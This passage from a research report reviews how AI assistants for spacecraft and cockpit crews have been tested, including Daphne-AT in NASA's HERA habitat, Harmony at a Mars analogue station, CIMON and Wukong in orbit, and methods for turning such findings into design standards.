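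Texas A&M Engineering, the college's news site, and Selva, Josan and colleagues, in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, describe how the assistant deals with a fault:

1. It receives live telemetry, the stream of sensor readings from the habitat, including oxygen, carbon dioxide and trace contaminants.
2. It compares each reading with its normal range and alerts the crew when one falls outside it.
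3. It suggests what could be causing the abnormal readings.
4. It gives the crew a procedure for fixing the problem.
5. It answers questions about the equipment, the fault and the procedure.

Most of its answers and recommendations come from a knowledge graph with several hundred entries and links, in which the entries are components, anomalies and procedures. For example, the entry for a carbon dioxide scrubber might link to a blocked-filter fault, which in turn links to the procedure for replacing the filter. The developers took most of this material from procedures that HERA crews had used. An assistant that relies on such a graph is unlikely to invent a procedure, as a language model might, but it can't help much with a fault that nobody entered.

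The crew works with Daphne-AT through a web page that has a graphical display and, in the original design, accepts questions in ordinary language.

The baseline version's alerts worked much like fixed alarms, so it would probably have missed the early stages of a slow rise in carbon dioxide. Dutta, Josan and colleagues acknowledge in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that it also could not use anything the crew told it. An astronaut who had just found the filter clean had no way to pass this on.

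### Students in a simulated habitat

HERA is rarely available, so the team built a 3D model of it in which people could handle virtual copies of the equipment. The team also wrote 18 scenarios in which one or more components fail.

*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, an early project update by Selva, Dutta and colleagues, describes a pilot study with five participants. After two hours of online training and a worked example, each participant resolved four anomalies with Daphne-AT and four without it, in separate sessions. Some started with the assistant and others without, so that practice would not always favour the same condition, although five people cannot be split evenly between two orders. The participants resolved more anomalies with the assistant and reported less workload. *Experimental Design & Pilot Testing for ECLSS Anomaly Resolution*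 (Kaur Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) reports that they also trusted it, but that only certain aspects of their situation awareness improved. The pilot was mainly useful for trying out the experiment's design.

*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) reports the main laboratory experiment. The 12 participants had science or engineering backgrounds and an average age of about 25. Each faced five urgent anomalies with the assistant and five without. One was a failed carbon dioxide scrubber. Participants followed the procedures that HERA crews use, so the experiment tested what an assistant adds to existing procedures.

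After each session, participants filled in standard surveys. The NASA Task Load Index measures workload on a scale from 0 to 100. For the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, participants rate how well they understood events. The table's last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect.

| Measure (average) | Without Daphne-AT | With Daphne-AT | Probability by chance |
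|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of 5 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.002 |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 66.0 | 45.5 | 0.002 |
| Situation awareness score | 4.4 | 5.2 | 0.052 |

Across the whole group, this comes to about 49 of 60 anomalies resolved with the assistant and 32 of 60 without it. That is a large gain, though participants with the assistant still failed to resolve nearly one anomaly in five. Participants were also faster with the assistant, according to Texas A&M Engineering.

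The result for situation awareness narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In 2022, Josan and colleagues called the score "marginally higher". The university's summary of the later journal article, *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), describes the score as not significantly changed.

The survey is a bigger problem than the threshold. Its usual scoring lowers a person's awareness score when the situation demands more of their attention, so an assistant that makes the task easier raises the score even if the user understands no more than before. People also rate themselves, and they can't mark themselves down for something they never noticed, such as a second failed component. A stricter test would be to pause the simulation, hide the displays and ask users how the carbon dioxide level is changing and when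 it will reach its limit.

The workload result is more convincing because the drop was large, about 20 points. But it doesn't show that Daphne-AT would meet NASA's workload limit, which is set on the Bedford scale, because there is no agreed way to convert the score to that scale. Future experiments could easily use both.

More than 70% of participants considered the assistant reliable and trustworthy. This is encouraging for a prototype, but a single overall rating cannot show whether their trust matched the assistant's actual reliability.

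### Sixteen people in HERA

According to NASA, HERA has three storeys, and its volunteers must pass physical and psychological assessments. Living there can be much more tiring than spending an afternoon in a laboratory, as a student volunteer might. In The Planetary Society's *HERA team completes 45-day mission to explore asteroid, from Texas* (2017), a member of an earlier crew describes weeks of restricted sleep and rationed coffee, which made it hard even to concentrate on a book.

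The team tested Daphne-AT there during four 45-day missions, each with a crew of four. In the first mission, from October to December 2021, each crew member worked alone on six anomalies, three with the assistant and three without. The whole crew then worked together on six harder anomalies, again using the assistant for three. If the later crews followed the same schedule, the campaign produced 96 individual attempts and 24 group attempts.

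Dutta and colleagues eventually dropped the natural-language interface for the HERA campaign. Speech recognition was much less accurate in HERA than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. Crew members handling equipment needed to talk to the assistant hands-free, which required a wake word, a spoken signal that tells the software to start listening. The developers also had to add a dictionary to distinguish words that sound alike, such as "two", "to" and "too".

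After the first mission, Selva and colleagues wrote that "all results so far" showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. But Texas A&M Engineering later reported that using Daphne-AT in HERA did not significantly affect how long participants took to resolve anomalies. The episode notes for TWiT's podcast interview with Selva, *More AI in Space* (2025), describe big benefits in the laboratory and "mixed results with experienced crews".

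The finding on time does not prove that the assistant made no difference, since the university gives neither the times nor a plausible range for the effect. It also leaves open whether crews resolved more anomalies or found the work easier. A crew with an hour of breathable air left would care about speed, but in many other cases a correct repair is worth a few extra minutes. (The university's article mentions eight crews, but the project's conference papers consistently give four missions, which makes 16 people.)

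The published trust scores come from a 12-statement survey. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports averages of 30.7 for the laboratory participants, 26.0 for HERA crew members working alone and 30.6 for crew members working as a group. Researchers total this survey in different ways, so these averages are useful only for comparison with each other.

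*Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) treats the students as novices and the HERA crews as experts. The evidence that experts are more sceptical is weak, because the gap of 4.7 points between students and crew members working alone has a standard error of about 4.1 and could easily be due to chance. The rise in trust during group sessions is also hard to interpret. In the first mission, at least, those sessions came second and used harder anomalies, so crews may have trusted the assistant more because they had spent longer with it, needed it more, or could discuss its advice with each other.

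### Why trained crews may have gained less

Selva attributes part of the difference to training and experience. HERA participants included engineers and pilots, and they had spent more time with the assistant and resolved more of the available anomalies. People who have already repaired a failed carbon dioxide scrubber twice don't need software to find the procedure again.

This explanation is plausible, but several other things changed between the laboratory and HERA. For example, the HERA crews had no natural-language interface, and they worked in a physical habitat, where carrying out a procedure can take much longer than clicking on virtual equipment. If a crew member needs 3 minutes to find the cause of a fault and 17 minutes to fix it, an assistant that halves the first step saves only 1.5 minutes out of 20. An experiment with three anomalies per person in each condition could easily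 miss a saving of that size.

The HERA result may also understate how useful an assistant would be on a real Mars mission. HERA crews had trained at most a few weeks earlier, whereas a Mars crew might face a fault it last practised two years before. Their expertise would help them understand the spacecraft, but they might remember a rare procedure no better than the students did. The team could test this by bringing HERA volunteers back after a year and giving them the same anomalies with and without Daphne-AT.

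The mixed result suggests that designers should not rely on student experiments to justify an assistant for professionals. It also suggests giving experienced users a quick route to the procedure they already want, while keeping the full diagnosis available for faults they don't recognise. The HERA sessions did not test such a design.

### Adding explanations

Two later experiments compared different versions of the assistant, which makes them more useful for writing guidelines. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups, whose assistant had high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed anomalies in two sessions, one with explanations for the assistant's recommendations and one without. The researchers recorded how many diagnoses were correct and how long diagnoses took, and used surveys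 to measure trust, workload, situation awareness and people's confidence in their answers.

Participants performed better with explanations, and their trust, situation awareness and confidence were higher. Jabbour and colleagues got a less favourable result with highlighted chest X-rays. One possible reason for the difference is that a spacecraft fault often shows up in several sensor readings, so an explanation can direct people to evidence they can check.

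The assistant's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust. If trust had been calibrated, it would have been lower in the groups with less accurate assistants. However, each participant saw only one level of accuracy and had no better assistant to compare it with. With about ten people per group, the study could also have missed a real difference.

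Still, it is worrying that explanations raised trust on average while the assistant's accuracy had no clear effect on it. If explanations make a poor assistant seem as trustworthy as a good one, they could increase automation bias even while they improve the average score. To rule this out, an experiment would need to report how often people accepted wrong diagnoses with and without explanations. The results also suggest that testers should ask people about both their trust in the assistant and their confidence in their own diagnosis, because only confidence clearly responded to the assistant's accuracy.

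*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) compared two levels of explanation. The basic version described each diagnosis's likelihood in words, while the advanced version gave numbers and a detailed justification. For a rise in carbon dioxide, the basic version might read "Blocked filter: likely", and the advanced one might put a blocked filter at 55% and a faulty sensor at 40%, and list the readings that support each. Each participant used both versions, in scenarios where the diagnosis was fairly certain and in others where it was not.

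People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations improved performance most in those cases. This result supports EASA's proposal on indicating confidence and suggests a way to fill the corresponding gap in NASA-STD-3001.

Regulators cannot yet tell from this experiment which part of the advanced explanation to require, because the numbers and the justification always appeared together. If the numbers produced most of the effect, a short list of percentages would be enough and would take less time to read. But percentages alone might give a false sense of precision if the justification mattered more. Testing a third version with only the numbers would show which part mattered more.

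Unlike this finding, the drone experiment by Agrawal and Cleland-Huang favoured short explanations. The difference may be because the drone viewers could not stop to read, while people diagnosing a life-support fault usually can.

### The planned experiment on initiative

The Texas A&M University project page lists two advanced skills for the assistant: giving explanations and taking initiative in a dialogue. The team planned experiments on both, but it appears to have published results only on explanations.

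Dutta and colleagues described a more active version of the assistant. If the readings fit both a clogged filter and a malfunctioning sensor, it would ask a crew member to look at the filter, combine the answer with the telemetry and update its diagnosis. If the filter was clean, the sensor would become the more likely cause. This version could use crew observations, which the baseline version could not. The assistant designed by Lopez-Francos and colleagues takes a similar approach when it asks about signs of an ammonia leak.

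An experiment on this version would have to separate the effect of the assistant starting conversations from the effect of it having better evidence. A crew might perform better only because of the evidence, even if the questions were annoying. Researchers could let some participants enter observations whenever they liked, and have the assistant ask others for the same observations at times it chose. Comparing the two groups would show whether having the assistant start conversations was worth the interruptions.

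### How far the results can support a guideline

The developers built the knowledge graph largely from HERA procedures and designed the scenarios around HERA equipment, so participants probably faced faults the graph already covered. This is a fair test of whether the assistant helps people find the right procedure, but it reveals almost nothing about how it handles faults nobody foresaw, which NASA asked about in its 2026 request for information. Testers could easily check this by deleting some anomalies from the graph before a session, then seeing whether the assistant reports no match or suggests the closest wrong match, and whether the crew notices.

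The early experiments are also limited because they compared an assistant with no assistant. Students did better with Daphne-AT, but the experiments don't show whether the alerts, the suggested causes or faster access to procedures made the difference. A searchable checklist might have achieved much of the gain at far lower cost. Printed charts are another alternative, and the notes for Selva's podcast interview list "Emergency Charts vs. AI" among the real-world limitations he discussed. A rule about how many causes to display, or whether to display them at all, would require comparing two assistants that differ only in that feature.

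The effect of practice is harder to remove. Alternating the order of sessions spreads it across both conditions, but people still learn during an experiment, and the number of realistic anomalies is limited. A crew member who completed both parts of the first HERA mission's schedule worked through 12 anomalies. By the last few, crew members working without the assistant set a much higher baseline than the students in the laboratory had.

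The project has still produced useful advice. *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier comparison of sessions with and without explanations and includes design recommendations. The failure of speech in HERA also reinforces Salazar's advice to test voice control under realistic conditions. None of this research advice is binding. NASA already required decision aids to provide explanations before the two later experiments were published, but their results could help it refine that requirement.

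### Harmony at the Mars Desert Research Station

In *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025) report a later test of Harmony, their voice assistant based on a language model. They gave it to seven people aged 21 to 31 who spent two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station, a simulated Mars base in Utah.

A user clicks a mouse to record a question. Software on the laptop turns the speech into text, a language model writes a short answer, and another program reads it aloud. The researchers first installed a model that could run on the laptop, but for the mission they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo because its answers were faster and more relevant. GPT-3.5-turbo requires an internet connection, and a crew at Mars would not have a usable one.

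The participants used Harmony once before the mission and then on days 4, 8 and 12. During the last session they were outdoors in heavy equipment and very tired. On each mission day they received five situations and had to ask Harmony for help. Some were serious, such as a dislocated shoulder, hypothermia or a failed water supply. Others involved making pancakes from dried ingredients or hosting a quiz.

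Participants rated 13 aspects of Harmony from −3 to +3, and every average was above 0.8, the usual threshold for a positive rating. However, ratings for efficiency, dependability, adaptability and usefulness were lower than in the session before the mission. Less experienced users wanted more detail, while experienced ones wanted short summaries, and Harmony could not adjust its level of detail.

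Harmony's "trust" rating rose during the mission, but in the questionnaire "trust" means users' belief that their data are safe. A separate rating of whether Harmony's information was reliable fell. The "trust" ratings for Harmony and Daphne-AT therefore measure different things.

Harmony's first answer satisfied participants 71% of the time, but some of the weakest results came from questions where bad advice could be dangerous. All seven participants accepted the first answer about pancakes, while only three did for hypothermia and two for purifying water. The water answers also had the lowest average quality rating, 1.9 out of 5, yet participants' average confidence in them was 69%, slightly above the overall average of 66%. Participants may have been thinking of the answer they eventually got after several attempts, but the gap between confidence and quality is a good reason not to use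 one as a measure of the other.

Hilgers and colleagues wanted to know how the harsh setting changed people's experience, but their study design makes this difficult to answer. Each mission day had different questions, so a fall in ratings could come from harder questions or from fatigue. Participants also took longer to speak their questions as the mission went on. The researchers interpret this as greater care, but some of the later questions were also longer. The one about composting averaged 30 words, compared with 12 for the quiz.

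Users themselves rated the answers, and nobody tried the same tasks with a manual. The study therefore provides evidence about what people like in an assistant, but very little about whether they would treat hypothermia correctly. A current model would probably answer most of these questions better than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but it would still need to work offline and have a control that is easier than a mouse to use in thick gloves.

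### Assistants in orbit

CIMON, a floating ball with a screen for a face, is the best-known assistant to have flown. Airbus and IBM built it for the German space agency. The astronaut Alexander Gerst tried it on the International Space Station in November 2018, in a session of about 90 minutes that included instructions for an experiment. In a video of the session, CIMON kept bringing up music after Gerst asked it to stop. An improved version reached the station in December 2019, and Luca Parmitano tested it in early 2020.

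These sessions showed that an assistant could float, find a face and hold a simple conversation in weightlessness. But they were demonstrations in which one astronaut talked to a robot for an hour or two, so they can't establish whether it reduces errors or workload.

China's Wukong, a language-model assistant, has had a more operational role. It began working on the Tiangong space station in July 2025, with one part on board and another on the ground for more demanding analysis. It answers questions about procedures and mission plans, and it supported the Shenzhou-20 crew during a spacewalk that August. The crew also had ground controllers to help them, so a successful outcome doesn't show what Wukong contributed.

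No published study appears to have compared crew performance with and without CIMON or Wukong under controlled conditions. This would be hard to arrange in orbit, where crews are small and their time is expensive. Operators could still collect useful evidence during normal work by logging how often crew members have to repeat a question, reject an answer or go back to the written procedure.

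## How is design guidance tested before it becomes a standard?

A product can follow a guideline without anyone knowing whether the guideline makes operations safer. For example, EASA has proposed that an assistant should indicate its confidence. An inspector checks compliance by looking for the confidence figure on the screen and reading the developer's evidence that it is accurate. To find out whether the figure helps, researchers have to let people work with and without it and count how often each group accepts wrong advice.

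Approval processes mostly check compliance. This is reasonable up to a point, because a regulator approves one product at a time and the applicant is responsible only for that product. But it relies on somebody having already established that the requirements help, and often nobody has. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper includes use cases that "serve as demonstrators" to verify that a design can achieve the objectives. If a runway-detection system achieves them all, that shows the objectives are workable, but not that the system would be more dangerous without them. Proxima, the use case for teamwork between pilot and AI, is hypothetical, so it can't even show that a real product could comply.

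NASA's limits on errors and workload and the summative tests of medical devices come closer to measuring safety, because both are based on how people perform. But they evaluate the product only as a whole, so a pass doesn't show which of an assistant's features helped, or whether one feature did harm that the others made up for.

### Agreement among experts

The easiest way to test guidance is to ask experts whether they agree with it. DECIDE-AI, a checklist published in May 2022, was tested this way on a large scale. It is for researchers reporting the first small studies of an AI decision aid in live clinical use, so it covers how to describe a study and not how to design the assistant.

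The developers used a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* describes the modified version common in medicine as a staged consultation that aims to end in consensus. The DECIDE-AI process included 151 experts from 18 countries, representing 20 stakeholder groups.

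The final checklist has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. Researchers should report which version of the software they tested, how they trained its users, how often users disagreed with it and why, what errors or harm occurred, and any changes to the system during the study. Some researchers now also use the checklist to plan their studies. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* describes a team that used it to guide the evaluation of a rule-based aid for managing the blood thinner warfarin.

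A Delphi process is good at finding omissions, since a nurse will think of things that a statistician won't, but it can't reveal what none of the participants know. If all 151 experts had believed that highlighting the relevant part of an X-ray protects doctors from wrong AI advice, they would have reached consensus quickly, and the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues would still have found no significant protection.

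Consensus on a guideline also doesn't ensure that anyone uses it. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 early clinical studies of AI for glaucoma against the DECIDE-AI checklist. On average, the studies covered 84.7% of the generic items, such as objectives and funding, but only 30.3% of the AI-specific ones, and none cited DECIDE-AI.

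Nine of the 19 studies came out before the checklist did, so the result is less of a failure than it appears. The highest score, 23 out of 38, went to a paper from 2020. The review shows what researchers tend to leave out, but it can't show whether the checklist improves their reports. Researchers could test that by comparing journals that require the checklist with similar journals that don't. Finding out whether better reports lead to safer assistants would take another study.

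### Trying guidelines out on real products

To write Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) collected 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers, grouped them into 35 concepts and cut the list to 20 guidelines. Eleven members of the team then tested these by looking for examples of each in 13 products, and merged or dropped those that rarely appeared. Eighteen guidelines remained, such as "Support efficient correction" and "Notify users about changes".

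Next, 49 people who worked in or studied interface design tried the guidelines on 20 popular products, including email, navigation and voice assistants. Each participant took one product and looked for places where it followed or violated each guideline. They reported 313 cases where a product followed a guideline, 277 violations and 89 neutral cases, and judged that a guideline did not apply in 106 cases.

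The mistakes were at least as useful as the examples because they showed which guidelines were unclear. In 56 cases, participants confused one guideline with another. "Make capabilities clear" and "Set expectations of quality" were easy to mix up, so the team reworded them as "Make clear what the system can do" and "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do". Eleven other experts then compared the old and new wordings of nine guidelines and preferred the new wording for eight. Five of the eleven still found the reworded pair about capabilities and quality hard to tell apart.

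This kind of testing shows that designers can understand a guideline and recognise it in a product. It is worth doing for any guideline that will become a mandatory requirement, because two inspectors who read a requirement differently will approve different products. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared Microsoft's guidelines with 113 from Google and 59 from Apple, and found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines.

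The choice of products also shaped the guidelines. The early list included "informing the user when to take control", but the team found few examples of it in consumer products and folded it into a general guideline about limiting the service when the system is uncertain. This matters for cockpits and spacecraft, because when to take control is one of the most important things an assistant can tell a pilot. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that high-risk fields such as robot-assisted surgery may need specialised guidelines, and that some of the 18 guidelines don't fit products without a screen.

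The test also did not measure what happens to users. A designer can correctly identify an explanation in a navigation app without knowing whether it helps drivers notice a bad route. Designers may also value guidelines for reasons other than solving design problems. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, found that people also used Google's guidebook for teaching and for communication between teams.

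### Putting one design through 165 questions

Aviation researchers have tested guidance by applying it to assistants that are still in development. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) sets out 165 requirements in eight areas:

- human-centred design
- roles and responsibilities
- sense-making, which includes shared situation awareness and explanation
- communication
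- teamworking
- errors and failure management
- competencies and training
- organisational readiness, such as staffing and acceptance by users.

The set shares 51 requirements with EASA's guidance but is much larger, because it also covers matters such as staffing, which EASA's human-factors objectives leave out. It is a research product for designers, and nobody has to follow it. The requirements are written as questions, partly because the field is too new for anyone to be sure of the best answer.

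Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, describe how a review works, using an earlier version with 160 questions:

1. A human-factors specialist, the design's owner, an AI developer and at least one pilot or controller who has tried a mock-up go through the questions together. They answer yes or no, or mark the question as irrelevant or too early to answer.
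2. They draw a diagram of who does what and when, including what the person and the software each know at every step.
3. They look for ways the sequence could break down, such as a lost connection or a change of shift.

Each analysis usually takes one to five days. The team applied the method to an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. They found that a broken connection could leave an old sequence on the controller's screen with no sign that it was out of date. Controllers taking over a shift also needed a short briefing on the assistant, so the team proposed adding one to the handover checklist.

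The cockpit use case is FOCUS, an assistant for a pilot who is flying alone and has just been severely startled, for example by a lightning strike. Startle can impair thinking for around 20 seconds. FOCUS detects startle from body sensors, tracks where the pilot is looking, and highlights the instrument the pilot should be looking at instead. The design team in Toulouse spent a day on the questions in December 2023, after simulator trials with commercial pilots.

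The review raised 27 issues. For example, the display needed to show more clearly whether the assistant was on, and the highlights might interfere with other alerts in an emergency. The team also decided to consider measuring workload and adding sound to direct the pilot's attention. Many questions about training and staffing had no answer yet because the design was at an early stage.

Finding 27 issues in a day is useful, and a missing on/off indication is much cheaper to fix in a prototype than in an aircraft. But the number of issues doesn't measure safety, and the same people might have found 20 issues, or 35, in a day of open discussion. To test whether the questions improve designs, researchers could have two similar teams review the same prototype, one with the questions and one without, and then have pilots try both revised versions without knowing which is which.

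### Changing one guideline at a time

An experiment can isolate the effect of a guideline by comparing two products that differ only in whether they follow it. *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) used this approach for all 18 Microsoft guidelines, in 18 separate surveys. Participants read short descriptions of two fictional products, then rated each one and chose between them.

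The test of the guideline on making clear what a system can do used two products that coached people practising a presentation. Users of one were told that it would give feedback on speaking speed, filler words and inappropriate language, while users of the other were told only that it would "help you improve your presentation style". Both products worked well most of the time for half the participants and only sometimes for the other half.

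About 1,300 people took part in the 18 surveys. Two surveys failed because participants did not notice the intended difference between the products. In almost all of the other 16, people preferred the product that followed the guideline. Some participants preferred the other product, most often because of concerns about privacy or trust.

In most surveys, the researchers found no evidence that the guideline's effect depended on how well the AI worked. That is encouraging for a company that wants people to like its product, but less so for safety. If following a guideline raises trust in a mediocre assistant as much as in a good one, it doesn't help people match their trust to the assistant's performance. The surveys were too small to rule out a modest difference, so the question needs more study before anyone can conclude that the effect is the same for both.

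Averages can also hide differences between people. In *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 16 of the experiments by participants' problem-solving styles, such as whether they avoid or tolerate risk when using technology. They found 112 patterns that were not visible in the overall results, though some may be due to chance, given how many comparisons were possible. Still, astronauts and pilots are unusual people with unusual training, so an average from the general public may not describe them well.

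Li and colleagues left out high-stakes products because they thought experts should evaluate those. Their participants never used the products, and the surveys measured feelings, trust and perceived quality. A version of the study for spacecraft would instead measure how many planted wrong diagnoses crews accept when using each assistant. The Daphne-AT project's closest study so far is Dutta and colleagues' comparison of two levels of explanation.

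Such experiments are scarce in high-risk work. A review of research on human-AI interaction in safety-critical industries, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found 481 articles, of which only 13 met its criteria.

### What public comment can add

Regulators usually publish a draft rule and invite comments before adopting it, as EASA did with NPA 2025-07. Suppose a draft required a cockpit assistant to speak its reasons aloud with every recommendation. Pilots would probably object that the speech would make radio calls hard to hear. A manufacturer might point out that the wording also applies to a simple fuel reminder, and a lawyer might notice a conflict with another regulation. The regulator could fix these defects without running a trial.

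Comments can't show how often pilots would accept wrong advice with and without spoken reasons. Even if a thousand pilots predict that the speech would distract them, they could be wrong, because people often misjudge what improves their performance. The number of comments on each side is also weak evidence, because companies and unions have more time and more reason to write than a pilot who would be only mildly affected.

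Consultation is much more informative when people submit data. An airline that has tried a similar assistant on 500 flights could report how often its pilots switched it off. A regulator could encourage this by stating which of a draft's assumptions it is least sure of and what evidence would change its mind.

People have a right to be heard on questions of values that affect them, and public comment also serves that purpose. Whether a machine should share authority with a pilot is partly such a question, so the European Cockpit Association's objection to shared authority would deserve an answer even if a trial found that sharing it reduced errors.

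### From NASA research to a requirement

A NASA research finding goes through several steps before it binds a spacecraft builder. Researchers first propose a guideline or candidate requirement. The office responsible for NASA-STD-3001 then decides whether the evidence justifies a change and, if it does, writes a "shall" sentence with a rationale. The change appears in a revision of the standard, and each programme decides how to apply it.

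Daphne-AT came out of a seven-project programme that NASA funded over seven years, according to *Space Human Factors Research* (2025). There appears to be no public record of a requirement resulting from the programme. The standard's automation requirements have not materially changed since its 2023 revision, which earlier findings may have influenced informally.

The last step is difficult. For example, the experiment by Dutta and colleagues on uncertain diagnoses might lead to the candidate requirement, "The system shall display the estimated likelihood of each diagnosis." NASA would then have to decide, without answers from the experiment, how accurate the estimates must be, how many diagnoses to list, and how an inspector would verify both.

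NASA could first put such a finding in its *Human Integration Design Handbook*, where designers could try it without having to comply. Their experience would show whether the wording works. That seems better than ignoring the finding or imposing it on every programme after one laboratory study.

### What 16 clean trials prove

Human trials of crew assistants are small, so a trial without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 16 people each use an assistant once, independently of one another, and nobody makes a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be well above zero.

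If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 16 go well is (1 − *p*)^16. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which all 16 trials would go well 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^16 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16), or about 17%. An assistant that led to a serious error in one use out of six would therefore have roughly a 5% chance of completing all 16 trials without one.

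| Independent trials, all without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger numbers of trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a serious error. If one error occurs, it takes about 4,700.

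NASA could not run this many trials in its sealed habitat. The four Daphne-AT missions probably produced about 60 attempts with the assistant, counting both individual and group attempts. At that rate, 3,000 attempts would take 200 missions of 45 days each, or almost 25 years without a break.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but trials on a single mission are not, because the crew members trained together, sleep badly on the same nights, face the same faults and talk to each other about the assistant. If one of them discovers that it confuses two valves, the other three will soon know, and a misunderstanding can spread just as easily.

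Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each crew and *r* measures how similar crewmates' results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For 16 people in four crews with *r* = 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, so they count as about 6.4 independent people, and the upper bound rises from 17% to about 37%. If crewmates always had the same result, there would be only four independent trials and the bound would be 53%. Nobody knows the value of *r* for crews using an assistant, so researchers should report results by crew as well as by person.

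Testing more crews doesn't fix a weakness that all the trials share. If every crew uses the same software and no scenario includes a drifting sensor, 3,000 trials without a failure wouldn't show how people cope when the assistant misreads one.

Small trials are still useful for finding common problems. If a confusing screen leads one user in five to make an error, a trial with 16 independent users has a 97% chance of exposing it. For a problem that affects one user in 100, the chance is only 15%. A trial of this size can therefore help improve a design, but it provides only weak evidence that serious errors are rare.

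### Fewer people, more simulated cases

Developers can reduce the number of human trials by measuring how often the assistant is wrong separately from how often people accept its wrong advice. Suppose automated tests on many thousands of cases show that the assistant gives dangerous advice once in 200 cases. Researchers then plant dangerous advice in 100 independent human trials, and people accept it 20 times. Multiplying 1 in 200 by 1 in 5 gives an estimate that people would accept dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000 cases.

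With 100 trials, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. The test may also underestimate the rate, because people who meet several planted errors in an afternoon become more suspicious than a pilot whose assistant has been right for six months. The planted errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, because an absurd diagnosis is easier to reject than a plausible one.

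The automated half of the calculation depends on how realistic the simulated cases are. Project Bluebird, a partnership of the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin of UK airspace to train and test AI controllers. The twin is a virtual copy that takes in data from the real airspace. It replays past traffic and predicts where aircraft will go, allowing for uncertainty in how each one climbs or descends.

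*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the team would have to show before anyone relied on the twin. It uses an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks one broad claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. The broad claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. One narrower claim might be that real aircraft stay within the predicted range of paths as often as the model estimates, with radar records as the evidence. The argument also lists its assumptions so that critics can challenge them.

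Keane and colleagues' framework lists the evidence they need to show that the twin meets this standard, which they do not yet claim. It covers accuracy and realism but leaves out safety and explanation for now. The twin also simplifies the busy lower airspace around London's airports, so an AI controller that did well in the simulation at cruising altitude might do badly in that airspace.

A similar argument could be made for testing a diagnostic assistant on a simulated life-support system, which could generate thousands of faults overnight. Human trials would still be needed, because an accurate model of a carbon dioxide scrubber can't predict how a tired astronaut will interpret a warning about the scrubber.

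### What recording in service could add

Everyday use produces far more cases than any trial. If an airline made 200 flights a day and its assistant gave one recommendation per flight, the airline would collect 3,000 cases in 15 days. EASA's proposed objectives EXP-08 and EXP-09 call for records of the system's automatic checks and of what the assistant and its user did, which would give researchers much of the data they need.

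An airline could use these records to calculate how often pilots reject advice, whether they reject it more often when the assistant's confidence is low, and how long they take to decide. A pilot who accepts every diversion within two seconds is probably not checking the reasons. If many pilots do this, the explanation isn't working, even if it worked well in the simulator.

The records would not show whether the advice was right. When a pilot diverts to Faro and lands safely, nobody learns whether Lisbon would have been safe too. A wrong recommendation that does no harm looks just like a good one. Somebody would have to review a random sample of cases, including uneventful ones, because investigating only incidents would miss the errors that happened to cause no harm.

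Records from one airline also have no comparison group. If errors fall after the airline introduces the assistant, the cause might be better training or calmer weather. The airline could introduce the assistant at randomly chosen bases first, as Penda Health did with its clinicians, and compare them with the other bases until all have it. This would test the whole assistant. To test one guideline, the airline could introduce a new form of explanation in the same way, provided the regulator had approved both versions.

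Pilots will want to know who can see the recordings. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a double bind in which investigators may ask a pilot after an accident why they followed faulty advice, or why they ignored good advice. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has long encouraged honest reporting by protecting pilots who report their own mistakes, with a few exceptions. An assistant that automatically reports every deviation could undermine that arrangement. If pilots expect punishment, they may accept advice simply because accepting it is easier to defend, and a high acceptance rate in the records would then have little to do with trust.

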